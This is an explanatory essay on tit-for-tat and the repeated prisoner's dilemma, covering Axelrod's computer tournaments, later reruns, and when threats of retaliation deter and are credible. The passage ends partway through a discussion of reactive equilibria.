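# Tit-for-tat, retaliation, and how hostile exchanges persist, end or draw in bystanders

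## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and the rule of tit-for-tat

Tit-for-tat is a rule for dealing repeatedly with the same party. A person who follows it cooperates at the first meeting and afterwards does whatever the other side did last time, returning friendly acts and answering each hostile act with one hostile act. The rule belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Political scientists and biologists have applied it to tariffs, trench warfare and bacteria.

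Retaliation can stop hostility by making it unprofitable, but it can also give the other side a new grievance. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, the political scientist Axelrod (1984) gives the example of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. If the United States carried on as usual, the Soviet Union might feel free to try something similar later. If the United States cut back its cooperation, the Soviet Union might retaliate, the United States might respond, and the two could settle into a mutual hostility that neither knew how to end.

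### A single round

Game theorists study this sort of choice with the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each pick one of two moves, cooperate (C) or defect (D), without knowing what the other will pick. The payoffs below are the usual ones, with the row player's points first.

| | Other plays C | Other plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **You play C** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **You play D** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who defects against a cooperator gets the temptation payoff, T = 5, and the cooperator gets the "sucker's payoff", S = 0. If both cooperate, each gets the reward, R = 3. If both defect, each gets the punishment, P = 1. Other numbers also produce a prisoner's dilemma as long as T > R > P > S.

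If you expect the other player to cooperate, defecting gives you 5 points and cooperating gives you 3, so defecting is better for you. If you expect them to defect, defecting gives you 1 point and cooperating gives you nothing, so defecting is still better. The other player can reason the same way, and you each end up with 1 point when you could each have had 3.

Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the single round. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own strategy, though the outcome need not be good for anyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story about prisoners to explain the game to an audience of psychologists. Two accomplices sit in separate cells, and each can get a lighter sentence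 by confessing against the other. Staying silent is cooperating (C), and confessing is defecting (D).

In a quarrel, C is a civil or peaceful act, which may be no more than letting a remark pass, and D is a hostile act, such as an insult, a blow or a new trade barrier. T is the payoff for a hostile act that meets no resistance, R is the payoff for peace, P is the payoff for a fight, and S is the victim's payoff. The two sides' payoffs need not be equal or even comparable, as long as each side ranks the four outcomes in this order, from best to worst. The players don't have to be selfish, since the payoffs already reflect everything each one cares about, including the other's welfare.

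The order of the payoffs does matter, and it differs in some quarrels. If a mutual fight is worse for each side than giving way to an opponent who fights, so that S > P, the game is "chicken", named after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses face. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2013), in *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?*, give it the payoffs T = 4, R = 3, S = 1 and P = 0. Someone who is sure of facing a hostile opponent in a single round does best to back down in chicken but to fight in the prisoner's dilemma.

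The basic game also leaves out much of what happens in real quarrels. In Axelrod's setup, the players cannot commit themselves to carrying out a threat, leave the game, or change each other's payoffs. Talk has no effect unless actions back it up. Each player sees correctly what the other did in the previous round. There are no bystanders, and neither player has watched the other deal with anyone else.

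### What repetition changes

The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma in January 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and from the start they had people play it repeatedly. Two of their colleagues played a hundred rounds for pennies, with somewhat different payoffs for each player. They would have earned nothing and 50 cents respectively if both had always defected, and 50 cents and a dollar if both had always cooperated. *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (Roth, 1993) reports that they took home 40 cents and 65 cents. Flood and Dresher took this as evidence that people do not play Nash equilibria.

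John Nash, after whom the equilibrium is named, disagreed. In his view the two men had played "one large multimove game", and nobody could treat it as a hundred separate ones. A strategy in the large game is a complete plan of action, including reactions to whatever the other player has done. Nash gave an example: cooperate until the other player defects, and then defect for ever. Two players who both follow this plan have a reason to cooperate in every round, provided that the game has no fixed last round and that later payoffs matter enough to them. (A last round that both can foresee is a difficulty, because nobody can retaliate after it.)

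How much later payoffs matter is the job of a single number, δ, which lies between 0 and 1. A point in the next round is worth δ points now, a point in the round after that is worth δ², and so on. There are two ways to read δ. It can be the probability that the players will meet for another round, or it can measure their patience, since most people would rather have a benefit today than tomorrow. The mathematics is the same either way. A steady income of one point per round is worth

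1 + δ + δ² + δ³ + … = 1/(1 − δ),

which comes to 10 points when δ = 0.9 and to about 1.4 points when δ = 0.3.

Against Nash's unforgiving player, cooperating throughout brings 3 points a round, for a total of 30 when δ = 0.9. Defecting throughout brings 5 points in the first round and 1 point in each later round, for a total of 14. When δ = 0.3, defection is the better choice, worth 5.4 points against 4.3 for cooperation. The threatened retaliation is the same in both cases and does the same damage in any given round, but it fails to deter when δ = 0.3 because too little of the damage falls in a future that the player cares about or expects to see.

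The repeated game also requires that 2R > T + S, a condition given in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025). Two players who meet repeatedly could take turns exploiting each other, so that each receives T and S alternately. With the payoffs above, each would average 2.5 points a round, which is less than the 3 points from steady cooperation. If T were 7, each would average 3.5 points, and the players would do better by taking turns than by cooperating. The condition rules this out. It also means that two parties to a feud who strike alternately are both worse off than they would be at peace, even though each wins some of the rounds.

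### The rule

Write xₜ for the partner's move in round t and yₜ for the move of the player who uses tit-for-tat. Then

y₁ = C, and yₜ = xₜ₋₁ in every later round.

A tit-for-tat player ignores the scores and everything that happened before the previous round, including who defected first. If a partner defects fifty times and then cooperates once, the player cooperates in the next round.

Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto entered tit-for-tat in the computer tournaments that Axelrod organised around 1980, and it won both of them. Knight and colleagues reprint the Fortran code of the second entry. Its working part is two short assignments, and the second sets the player's move equal to the opponent's last one. The idea behind the rule was older. In *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism* (1971), the biologist Robert Trivers had argued that natural selection can favour costly help to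 unrelated individuals when they are likely to return it and helpers can withhold help from cheats.

Six rounds are enough to see how the rule behaves. The table gives the moves in order and the total points, without discounting.

| Partner | Partner's moves | Tit-for-tat's moves | Partner's points | Tit-for-tat's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | C C C C C C | C C C C C C | 18 | 18 |
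| Always defects | D D D D D D | C D D D D D | 10 | 5 |
| Another tit-for-tat player | C C C C C C | C C C C C C | 18 | 18 |
| Defects on and off | D D C D C C | C D D C D C | 14 | 14 |

The matches against the unconditional cooperator and against another tit-for-tat player look the same, so an observer couldn't tell which partner would have retaliated against a defection. Against the unconditional defector, the tit-for-tat player loses the first round 5 to 0, and then both players get 1 point a round for the rest of the match.

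The on-and-off defector is the most instructive partner. It defects in round one and takes 5 points. In round two both players defect. In round three the partner cooperates, but the tit-for-tat player is still answering the defection of round two and takes 5 points in turn. The partner defects again in round four and gains another 5 points, which the tit-for-tat player matches by retaliating in round five. By round six the scores are level and both are cooperating.

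No partner can outscore a tit-for-tat player by more than 5 points, the difference in score when one player defects and the other cooperates. The gap between their totals changes only in such rounds. Once the partner has defected against cooperation, the tit-for-tat player defects in every round until the partner has cooperated. To gain another 5-point lead, the partner must therefore first cooperate against a defection, which closes the gap. After any round, the gap is 5 points if the partner has just defected and zero if the partner has just cooperated, so the tit-for-tat player never finishes ahead. If later points are discounted, the points the tit-for-tat player regains are worth slightly less than those it lost earlier, so it can finish slightly behind even after regaining them, though still by no more than 5 points.

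Duersch and colleagues prove the same kind of bound for every symmetric game with two players and two moves, including chicken. The bound can fail when there are three moves. In one of their examples, an opponent leads the copying player through a repeating cycle of three moves and gains 8 points each time through, without limit. Real quarrels usually offer more than two moves, so I would not rely heavily on the guarantee outside the simple game.

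Finishing level or slightly behind is a poor result only if the aim is to beat the partner. A tit-for-tat player does better with 18 points each than by losing 10 to 5, and would do better than by winning 10 to 5. People find this hard to accept. Axelrod used to have pairs of students play several dozen rounds. He told them to collect as many points as they could, as if each were worth a dollar, and to ignore their partner's score. They compared scores anyway. Sooner or later one defected to get ahead, the other defected to avoid falling behind, and when one later tried to make peace, the other suspected a trick.

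### Two ways for a quarrel to end

A quarrel between neighbours may be over because one of them has moved to another city and they never meet again, which ends the interaction itself. It may also be over because they now say good morning to each other, in which case the hostility has ended but the interaction continues.

δ concerns only the first kind of ending, because it is the chance of another round, friendly or not. In the table, the match against the unconditional defector stops after round six with both players still defecting. The match against the on-and-off defector is peaceful by then, and if there is a seventh round, the tit-for-tat player will play C.

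A conflict can end because the opponents never meet again or because they reach a truce, and these endings give people different reasons to act. Someone who expects never to see an opponent again can strike once more without fear of retaliation, while someone who expects a truce risks losing it by provoking retaliation. Calling a conflict "endless" is therefore ambiguous. It may mean that the parties will keep meeting, which is the condition under which restraint can benefit them, or that neither shows any sign of stopping.

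### How much equilibrium settles

A long future makes peace possible but not certain. The general result is the folk theorem, so called because it circulated among game theorists before anyone published it. It holds that if players are patient enough, any average payoffs the game allows can arise in a Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game, provided that each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others can force on them. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a stronger version, in which the threats that support the equilibrium must also be credible.

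In the prisoner's dilemma above, a player who always defects gets at least 1 point a round whatever the other does, so patient players can sustain almost any pattern that gives both of them more than that. Two tit-for-tat players who are cooperating are in equilibrium if δ is high enough, while two players who always defect are in equilibrium at any δ, since neither can gain by being the only one to cooperate. In other equilibria, both players cooperate in half the rounds, or in a tenth of them.

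No strategy is best against every partner. The best reply to a partner who always defects is to defect every time, but the best reply to Nash's unforgiving player, when the future matters enough, is never to defect. A player who does not know which partner they face needs a rule that does tolerably well against both, and against many others. Axelrod used his tournaments to look for such a rule.

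## What the computer tournaments showed

Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs that played the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each program played against every other program, a copy of itself, and a program called Random that cooperated or defected with equal probability. A program could use the full history of the match to choose its next move. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, as in the tables above. The program with the highest total score across all its matches won, whether or not it had outscored any particular opponent.

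### The two tournaments

Fourteen programs entered the first tournament, mostly from people who had published on game theory. The entrants knew in advance that every match would last 200 rounds. Two programs that always cooperated would get 600 points each, and two that always defected would get 200 each. Tit-for-tat, entered by Anatol Rapoport, averaged 504 points a match. An entry by Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi came second with 500, and Random came last with 276. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reprints the scores; its first author is Amnon Rapoport, not Anatol.

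Axelrod sent a detailed analysis of these results to everyone who wanted to enter the second tournament, which he also advertised in magazines for computer hobbyists. He received 62 programs from six countries and added Random, making a field of 63. The entrants ranged from a ten-year-old to professors of physics and evolutionary biology. They all knew tit-for-tat had won the first tournament, and anyone could submit it again, but only Anatol Rapoport did. It won again, by a very small margin.

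For the second tournament, Axelrod made the last round unpredictable. The rules gave each round a 0.00346 chance of being the last, which makes δ about 0.997. In practice, he drew five match lengths beforehand and used the same five for every pair of programs. His report lists only four: 63, 77, 151 and 308 rounds. Knight and colleagues infer from the average he gave that the fifth was 156.

Axelrod then simulated what would happen if people gave up unsuccessful rules and copied successful ones. All the programs began with equal shares of a population. In each generation, the simulation multiplied each program's share by its average score against the current mix, then divided the result by the population's average score. If a program scored 10% above average, its share grew by 10%. No new rules could appear, so the simulation left out mutation, which a full model of evolution would include.

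By the fiftieth generation, the programs from the bottom third of the tournament had almost disappeared. Paul Harrington's program, the only one in the original top fifteen that was ever the first to defect, grew for about two hundred generations by exploiting weaker programs. It then shrank as they died out, and was extinct by the thousandth generation. By then, tit-for-tat was the most common program and was still growing faster than any other.

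### The five properties

Axelrod argued that tit-for-tat succeeded because it was nice, provocable, forgiving, not envious and simple. The evidence is much stronger for some of these traits than for others.

Here, a "nice" program is one that is never the first to defect. Not counting defections in the last few rounds, eight programs in the first tournament were nice, and they took the top eight places with averages between 472 and 504. The best of the others averaged 401. In the second tournament, fourteen of the top fifteen programs were nice, and only one of the bottom fifteen was. Two nice programs cooperate with each other throughout and score about 600 points each in a 200-round match. Eight of the fifteen programs in the first tournament were nice, so more than half of a nice program's matches were of this kind. The advantage depends on having enough nice partners, and a lone nice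 program among unconditional defectors would not have it.

A provocable program retaliates promptly against an unprovoked defection. The first tournament gave little sign that this mattered. "Tit-for-two-tats", which defects only after two defections in a row, would have won it, and Axelrod had sent that program to the entrants as a sample. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second tournament, where it came 24th. It did badly against opponents such as David Gladstein's Tester, which defects in the first round to see what happens. If the partner retaliates, Tester cooperates once and then plays tit-for-tat. Otherwise it soon settles into defecting every other round. Since Tester never defects twice running, tit-for-two-tats never retaliates and gets nothing in the rounds when Tester defects. Tit-for-tat defects in round two and has no further trouble. Tester finished only 46th,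 so testing for weak opponents was not a good policy either.

Forgiveness means returning to cooperation after the other side has defected. Tit-for-tat does so as soon as its partner cooperates again. An entry called Friedman, which followed Nash's plan of permanent retaliation, never did, and it averaged 473 points. It scored lower than tit-for-tat because of its games with two opponents, Downing and Graaskamp. Downing estimated how likely its partner was to cooperate after Downing cooperated and after it defected. It began by assuming that its moves made no difference, so it defected in the first two rounds. Against tit-for-tat, it then learned that cooperation scored higher. Against Friedman, which never cooperated again after the first defection, Downing could not learn this and kept defecting. Tit-for-tat scored 597 points against each of the two opponents, while Friedman scored 207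 against Downing and 307 against Graaskamp.

If one drops Downing and Graaskamp from the table that Rapoport and colleagues reprint, Friedman, which retaliates permanently, averages 507 points and tit-for-tat 490. Friedman did better largely because it lost less to Random. Forgiveness helped in the first tournament because Downing and Graaskamp could change their behaviour in response to it.

A non-envious player does not try to outscore its partner. In the first tournament, tit-for-tat tied with seven of its fourteen opponents and lost to the other seven, never by more than 5 points on average, the bound derived above. It came first because the programs that beat it lost far more points in fights with each other.

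Simplicity is the weakest explanation for tit-for-tat's success. Tit-for-tat was the simplest entry in both tournaments, and Axelrod argued that partners could easily recognise it and see that exploiting it was hopeless. Yet short programs did no better on average than long ones in the second tournament. Most of the entrants also knew about tit-for-tat before they wrote their programs, so it may have been easy to cooperate with because it was famous.

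### Rerunning the second tournament

The programs from the first tournament are lost. The entrants' Fortran code for the second survives, but the final version of the program that ran the matches does not. Knight and colleagues made the small changes that modern compilers require and wrote a Python interface that calls the original functions, so they did not have to guess what any entrant had meant. Some programs choose moves at random, so Axelrod's published ranking partly reflects luck. Knight and colleagues ran the tournament 25,000 times, with the same five match lengths each time.

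Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the reruns. A program by Otto Borufsen, which had come third in the original tournament, won about 31%, and seven other programs won the rest. Tit-for-tat averaged 2.878 points a round and Borufsen's program averaged 2.861. With different random numbers, Borufsen's program could easily have won the original tournament.

Forty of the 63 programs changed rank, usually by one to three places. Danny Champion's program fell from second to twelfth. It cooperates for the first ten rounds, plays tit-for-tat for the next fifteen, and then defects only if the partner has just defected, has cooperated in less than 60% of rounds so far, and has a cooperation rate below a randomly drawn number. The surviving code never resets its count of the partner's cooperative moves, so counts from one match could carry over to the next and make a hostile partner look more cooperative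 than it was. Knight and colleagues corrected this bug for their reruns. They could not tell whether it had affected the original ranking, because it would have had no effect if Axelrod had run each match separately.

### How Borufsen's program escapes alternating retaliation

A single defection can trap tit-for-tat in a long run of retaliation, as one of its matches in the first tournament showed. Its opponent, Joss, plays tit-for-tat except that it answers cooperation with defection one time in ten. In the match, which Axelrod printed, both cooperated for five rounds and Joss defected in the sixth. Tit-for-tat retaliated in the seventh, when Joss was already cooperating again. Joss answered that retaliation in the eighth round, and tit-for-tat answered Joss in the ninth. This alternating retaliation continued until round 25, when Joss made another unprovoked defection while tit-for-tat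 was also defecting. After that, neither cooperated again. They finished with 236 and 241 points, whereas steady cooperation would have given them 600 each.

Borufsen's program normally plays tit-for-tat, but it can detect this pattern. Its rules are set out in Axelrod-Python's *Source code for axelrod.strategies.axelrod_second*, part of an open-source library of strategies. Before each move, the program checks whether the two players have just made different moves and whether each has copied the other's previous one. When this has been true three times in a row, the program replaces its next defection with cooperation. Suppose that its partner plays tit-for-tat and makes a single stray defection after a period of peace:

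| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Partner** | D | C | D | C | D | C | C |
| **Borufsen's program** | C | D | C | D | C | C | C |
| **Tit-for-tat in its place** | C | D | C | D | C | D | C |

The first five rounds are the same whether the partner faces tit-for-tat or Borufsen's program. In round six, tit-for-tat would defect in response to the partner's defection in round five, but Borufsen's program cooperates. The partner, which copies its opponent's last move, then cooperates in round seven, and both go on cooperating. (The partner's row shows its match against Borufsen's program; against tit-for-tat it would defect again in round seven.) Borufsen's program therefore gets 3 points instead of 5 in round six, but 3 instead of 0 in round seven. It never makes up the 5-point lead that the partner took, but each further pair of cooperative rounds brings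 it 6 points, where continued retaliation would have brought 5.

Borufsen's program has a second mechanism, for escaping mutual defection, which makes it cooperate once after three rounds in which both players have defected. A tit-for-tat partner copies this a round later, when Borufsen's program is already defecting again, so the two alternate retaliation until the first mechanism ends it.

An opponent that kept defecting could exploit these peace offers. From round 27 on, the program reviews its opponent every 25 rounds. It defects until the next review if the opponent has cooperated fewer than three times or if the opponent's moves look random. It tests for randomness by checking how many of the opponent's cooperative moves came in reply to cooperation. The extra rules brought little benefit in 1980, when most opponents were cooperative anyway.

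### Other ways to pick a winner

Rapoport and colleagues object that Axelrod never justified ranking programs by total points. Football leagues, for example, do not rank teams by total goals. When they ranked the programs of the first tournament by the number of opponents each had outscored, tit-for-tat came last with none. The leader on this count, with twelve, had come eleventh on points. Across the whole field, the two rankings were essentially unrelated (a correlation of −0.10). In a 2004 tournament with 223 programs and occasional random errors, the correlation was −0.45, so programs that beat more opponents tended to earn fewer points.

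The choice of criterion does matter, but counting wins seems a poor way to judge most quarrels. A program that always defects never scores lower than its partner in a match. Ranking by wins would therefore reward permanent hostility, even if the program earned one point a round while others earned three.

Rapoport and colleagues also changed the format by dividing the fifteen programs into three groups of five and sending the winner of each group to a final. They repeated this for all 756,756 possible draws. Tit-for-tat reached the final more often than any other program, in 42% of draws, but won only 11% of the tournaments. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program won 30%, and an entry by William Stein and Amnon Rapoport won 25%.

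The table of scores suggests why. Each of these two programs got 600 points against tit-for-tat and left it with 595. Those totals fit 198 rounds of cooperation, one unanswered defection and a final round of mutual defection. The finals were mostly between nice programs that otherwise cooperated, so a few points gained at the end could decide them. Late defection of this kind works only when a program knows which round is the last, and in the second tournament none did. Tit-for-tat also tied for last in a round robin among the eight nice programs alone, but that result is even less damaging, since the eight totals lie within about five points of each other out of nearly 4,800.

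Rapoport and colleagues' last point, which is harder to answer, concerns the payoffs. The definition of a prisoner's dilemma also allows T = 200, R = 1, P = −1 and S = −200. A player who cooperated while the other defected would then lose as many points in one round as 200 rounds of mutual cooperation would earn. Rapoport and colleagues suspect that tit-for-tat would not win under such payoffs. They did not run that tournament, but they cite simulations by Tobias Kretz in which different payoffs produced different winners.

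### Other opponents, and mistakes

A tournament can establish how well a rule does against particular opponents, under particular payoffs and match lengths, but not that the rule is best in general. Axelrod knew this and tried to vary the mix of opponents. He found that scores against five of the programs predicted almost all the differences in overall score, and he constructed six hypothetical tournaments that gave extra weight to different types of opponent. Tit-for-tat won five and came second in the other. But all the opponents still came from the same 63 programs.

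That field was unusually cooperative. In the reruns by Knight and colleagues, the programs cooperated in 75% of all rounds, and only those in the bottom 14% of the ranking cooperated less than half the time. Many entrants had designed their programs to resemble tit-for-tat or to get along with it. Knight and colleagues then ran nearly 79 million tournaments, adding every possible combination of one, two, three or four strategies from a pool of 209 others.

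| Newcomers added | Won by tit-for-tat | Won by Borufsen's program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 15% |
| 2 | 72% | 27% |
| 3 | 61% | 37% |
| 4 | 75% | 22% |

The newcomers won fewer than 2% of these tournaments. Knight and colleagues attribute this to the mix of programs in each field rather than to tit-for-tat's strength. The original programs still made up more than nine tenths of each field, and they suited tit-for-tat so well that a few newcomers could hardly change the result.

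In a single tournament of all 272 strategies, Borufsen's program was the best of the original entries, in 16th place. Machine learning had produced eleven of the fifteen strategies above it. The training algorithm repeatedly varies a rule's settings, such as the entries in a table that gives a move for each recent history, and keeps the variants that score best. The resulting strategies cooperated with one another and exploited weaker opponents. Harrington's program had also prospered by exploiting weaker opponents, until those opponents died out in Axelrod's simulation. A single tournament has no later generations, so the new winners' scores do not show whether they would decline in the same way.

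Even 272 strategies are a tiny sample of the possible ones. A 200-round match has roughly 10¹²⁰ possible histories, and a complete strategy has to specify a move after each one. Knight and colleagues put the total number of strategies at around 2 to the power of 10¹²⁰.

The original tournaments also had no noise, which is any mistake in carrying out a move or perceiving the other side's. Noise hurts tit-for-tat because one accidental defection can start the kind of exchange it had with Joss. Knight and colleagues reran the 63-program tournament with a 1% chance that any intended move would flip. Cooperation fell from 75% to 65% of rounds, and tit-for-tat dropped below Borufsen's program, which came tenth. The new winner cooperated in 61% of rounds, slightly less than the average program, while tit-for-tat cooperated in 70%.

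In the field of 272, tit-for-tat came 70th with 1% noise and 69th with 5%. The best original entry with 1% noise came fifth, after finishing 47th in Axelrod's tournament. The best with 5% came third, after finishing 36th in his. Their more elaborate rules had apparently been of little use when no mistakes occurred. Knight and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is somewhat unfair to the other entrants, because many would have written different programs had they expected mistakes.

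In the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2025), Nikoleta Glynatsi, Vincent Knight and Marc Harper ran 195 published strategies through thousands of tournaments to find what winners have in common when conditions change. Two of Axelrod's properties still helped, with qualifications. Being nice helped when there was no noise or when matches were long. Reciprocating helped when strategies retaliated promptly in short matches and were more generous in noisy ones. Contrary to his advice against envy and cleverness, successful strategies were often complicated and slightly envious.

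They also found that winners adjust their level of cooperation to the average in their tournament. This is hard to do in a real quarrel, where a person may know little about how the other side behaves, let alone how everyone else does.

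## When the threat of retaliation deters, and whether it is credible

A tournament's result depends on which strategies enter. The case of two players who both follow tit-for-tat, and know that the other does, is simpler and needs no simulation. They cooperate from the first round and keep cooperating if neither could gain by attacking, which depends on how the other would respond.

### Deterring a first offence

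Suppose Anna plays tit-for-tat and Ben is thinking of defecting against her. Anna's next move depends only on Ben's last one, so Ben is always in one of two situations: she is about to cooperate or about to defect. Whatever is best for him in one of these situations is best every time it recurs. He therefore has only three plans to compare: always cooperating, always defecting, or alternating, which means defecting when Anna is about to cooperate and cooperating when she is about to defect.

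Steady cooperation is worth R/(1 − δ) to him. Permanent defection brings T once and P in every later round, for a total of T + δP/(1 − δ). It fails to pay if

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Alternating starts with a single defection followed by a return to cooperation. Ben gets T and then S, where peace would have given him R twice, and after those two rounds Anna is ready to cooperate again. This fails to pay if T + δS ≤ R + δR, or

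δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

If one such raid pays, so does the next, which means that the same condition covers the whole alternating plan.

With the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the two thresholds are 1/2 and 2/3, so δ must be at least 2/3 to meet both. At δ = 0.6, peace is worth 7.5 points to Ben, permanent defection 6.5, and alternating 7.8. Anna's retaliation would deter him from permanent defection, but not from alternating between raiding her and taking one blow in return.

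The second threshold compares what Ben gains from a raid, T − R = 2, with what he loses in the next round when Anna retaliates, R − S = 3. Deterrence is easier when a surprise attack gains less, when retaliation hurts more, or when the next round matters more. Axelrod (2000) calls the weight of the next round "the shadow of the future". The first section's requirement that 2R > T + S keeps the threshold below 1, so raiding is always unprofitable if the next round matters enough.

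### Carrying out the threat

Now suppose that Ben defects anyway, perhaps by mistake, and then goes back to playing tit-for-tat. Anna cooperated in that round, so Ben will cooperate in the next. If Anna retaliates, she gets T while Ben gets S, and then Ben answers her retaliation. The two have entered alternating retaliation, which from that point on is worth

(T + δS)/(1 − δ²)

to Anna. If she lets the offence pass, both cooperate from then on and she gets R/(1 − δ). At δ = 0.9, the first amount is about 26.3 points and the second is 30. Carrying out her threat costs her 3.7 points.

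Retaliating is Anna's best move only if δ ≤ (T − R)/(R − S), which is the condition for deterring Ben with the inequality reversed. Ben copies Anna's last move, so he will cooperate next, just as he would have if he had never attacked. Anna therefore faces the same choice Ben faced earlier, whether to attack someone who is about to cooperate and will strike back afterwards. If the future matters enough to make attacking a bad idea for Ben, it also makes retaliating a bad idea for Anna.

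Game theorists test threats for this weakness with a condition called subgame perfection, which Reinhard Selten introduced in 1965. A subgame is the rest of a game after a particular history of moves. A pair of strategies is subgame perfect if it is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those the players would never reach if they kept to their strategies. The survey *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes it as "a credibility test".

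According to *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, a course chapter from Northwestern University, it is enough to check that no player could ever gain by changing one move and then returning to the strategy, rather than check every possible plan after every possible history, which would take forever. Tit-for-tat players look back only one round, so there are four cases, which the table gives from one player's point of view.

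| Last round | Tit-for-tat move | Best move only if | With standard payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | Cooperate | δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) | δ ≥ 2/3 |
| Only the other player defected | Defect | δ ≤ (T − R)/(R − S) | δ ≤ 2/3 |
| Only this player defected | Cooperate | δ ≥ (P − S)/(T − P) | δ ≥ 1/4 |
| Both defected | Defect | δ ≤ (P − S)/(T − P) | δ ≤ 1/4 |

The last two rows concern mutual defection. If both players have just defected, tit-for-tat keeps them defecting forever, which is worth 10 points to each at δ = 0.9. A player who cooperates once instead gives up a point now, but the other player copies that cooperation in the next round. The two then alternate in retaliating, which is still worth 23.7 points to the player who cooperated first, so only a very impatient player would keep defecting.

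The first two rows together require δ to be exactly 2/3, and the last two together require it to be exactly 1/4. So with the standard payoffs, two players using tit-for-tat are never in a subgame perfect equilibrium.

With other payoffs, tit-for-tat can pass the test in one case, which requires that cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the other player's by b, whatever the other does. Game theorists call such payoffs additive. Both fractions in the table then equal c/b, and tit-for-tat passes if δ happens to equal c/b too. For example, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 point and raises the other's by 2, so δ has to be 1/2. At that value, Ben gets 4 points in total from permanent cooperation, from permanent defection and from alternating. Anna's threat is credible because retaliating doesn't lower her total, but it gives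 Ben no positive reason to cooperate.

Kalai, Samet and Stanford (1988), in *A Note on Reactive Equilibria in the Discounted Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this equilibrium "accidental" because it depends on a coincidence between the payoffs and the players' patience, δ. They also prove a result that applies beyond tit-for-tat. If one player follows a deterministic rule that looks only at the other player's past moves, however far back, then whatever strategy the other player uses, the only subgame perfect equilibrium that survives small changes in δ is the one in which both always defect. A player whose threats are to be credible must therefore also take their own past moves into account, including whether they defected first.

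### Two different aims

Anna wants Ben to expect retaliation, but she would rather not retaliate if he attacks anyway. If he knew that she would let one defection pass, he could collect 5 points now and 30 from the next round on. That is worth 32 points today, compared with 30 for keeping the peace, and he could try it again later. A reputation for letting offences pass encourages the first one, while retaliating afterwards loses the points just calculated. The aims of deterring an attack and responding well to one therefore conflict, and later sections discuss rules that try to serve both by forgiving some offences or by accepting deserved retaliation.

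The calculation also assumes that Anna knows what sort of opponent she has. If Ben is a tit-for-tat player who defected by mistake, she should overlook it. If he is like Tester, the tournament program that defected to see whether anyone would hit back, he will keep taking advantage of her if she overlooks it. A victim usually can't tell these opponents apart after one hostile act, so retaliating may be sensible even though it would be a mistake against a known tit-for-tat player.

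### Credible threats that never end, or end on schedule

Nash's plan of cooperating until the first defection and then defecting for ever is called grim trigger. It can pass the test that tit-for-tat fails, but only if a player's own defection sets it off as well as the other's. *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* explains why. Suppose Ben defects against Anna, and each reacts only to the other's defections. Anna will now defect for ever. Ben has suffered no defection yet, so under his rule he must cooperate in the next round, when she is certain to defect. He would do better to defect at once. This problem disappears if a defection by either player commits both to defecting for ever, because neither can gain by being the only one to cooperate.

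Grim trigger also deters at a lower δ than tit-for-tat, 1/2 instead of 2/3, because an offender can't restore peace by accepting one retaliation. But a single mistake ends the peace permanently.

A third possibility is a punishment of fixed length. After any defection, both players defect for, say, two rounds and then cooperate again, regardless of what either does in the meantime. The course chapter shows that this threat is also credible if the players are patient enough. With the standard payoffs, two rounds of punishment deter if δ is at least about 0.62, and three rounds if it is at least about 0.54. One round is never enough, because an offender gains 2 points by defecting and loses only 2 in the following round of mutual defection, when they count for less.

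The next table compares these responses at δ = 0.9, when peace is worth 30 points. The first two columns of points count from the round after the offence. The last column adds the 5 points the offender took and discounts the points that follow by one round.

| Response to one defection | Victim's future points | Offender's future points | Offender's total from attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let it pass | 30 | 30 | 32 |
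| Alternating retaliation | 26.3 | 23.7 | 26.3 |
| Two rounds of mutual defection | 26.2 | 26.2 | 28.6 |
| Grim trigger | 10 | 10 | 14 |

All three forms of retaliation deter, since each leaves the offender with less than 30. Grim trigger punishes much more than deterrence requires. The fixed punishment deters by a small margin, and the victim, Anna, loses about as much from it as from alternating retaliation. Of these two, only the fixed punishment is credible, because once it has begun Anna can't shorten it by being peaceful on her own, whereas she could end the alternation at once by letting Ben's offence go.

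Subgame perfection is a limited standard of credibility, because it tests only whether one player could gain by acting alone. Two people in a grim-trigger war would each gain 20 points by agreeing to start afresh. If Ben expects Anna to accept such an offer, the threat of endless war will not deter him much. The fixed punishment has the same flaw on a smaller scale, and it also requires both sides to agree on when the punishment started.

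### How often a player has to retaliate

The rules so far retaliate against every defection. In *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games*, Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2026) work out how much less retaliation would be enough to deter defection. They study players who react only to the other's last move, cooperating with probability p if the other cooperated and q if the other defected. Tit-for-tat has p = 1 and q = 0. Payoffs are additive, with cost c and benefit b, and players care only about their average payoff over infinitely many rounds.

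Against such a player, someone who always cooperates averages pb − c a round, and someone who always defects averages qb. Cooperation is the better choice if p − q, which measures how much more kindly the player treats a peaceful act than a hostile one, is greater than c/b. No other pattern of moves can beat both of these plans, because with additive payoffs the average depends only on how often each side cooperates, not on when.

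It follows that two players who use the same rule can be in equilibrium in three ways:

- They keep the peace if they start peacefully, always answer cooperation with cooperation, and let a defection pass with a probability of at most 1 − c/b.
- They stay hostile if they never let a defection pass and answer cooperation with cooperation at most c/b of the time.
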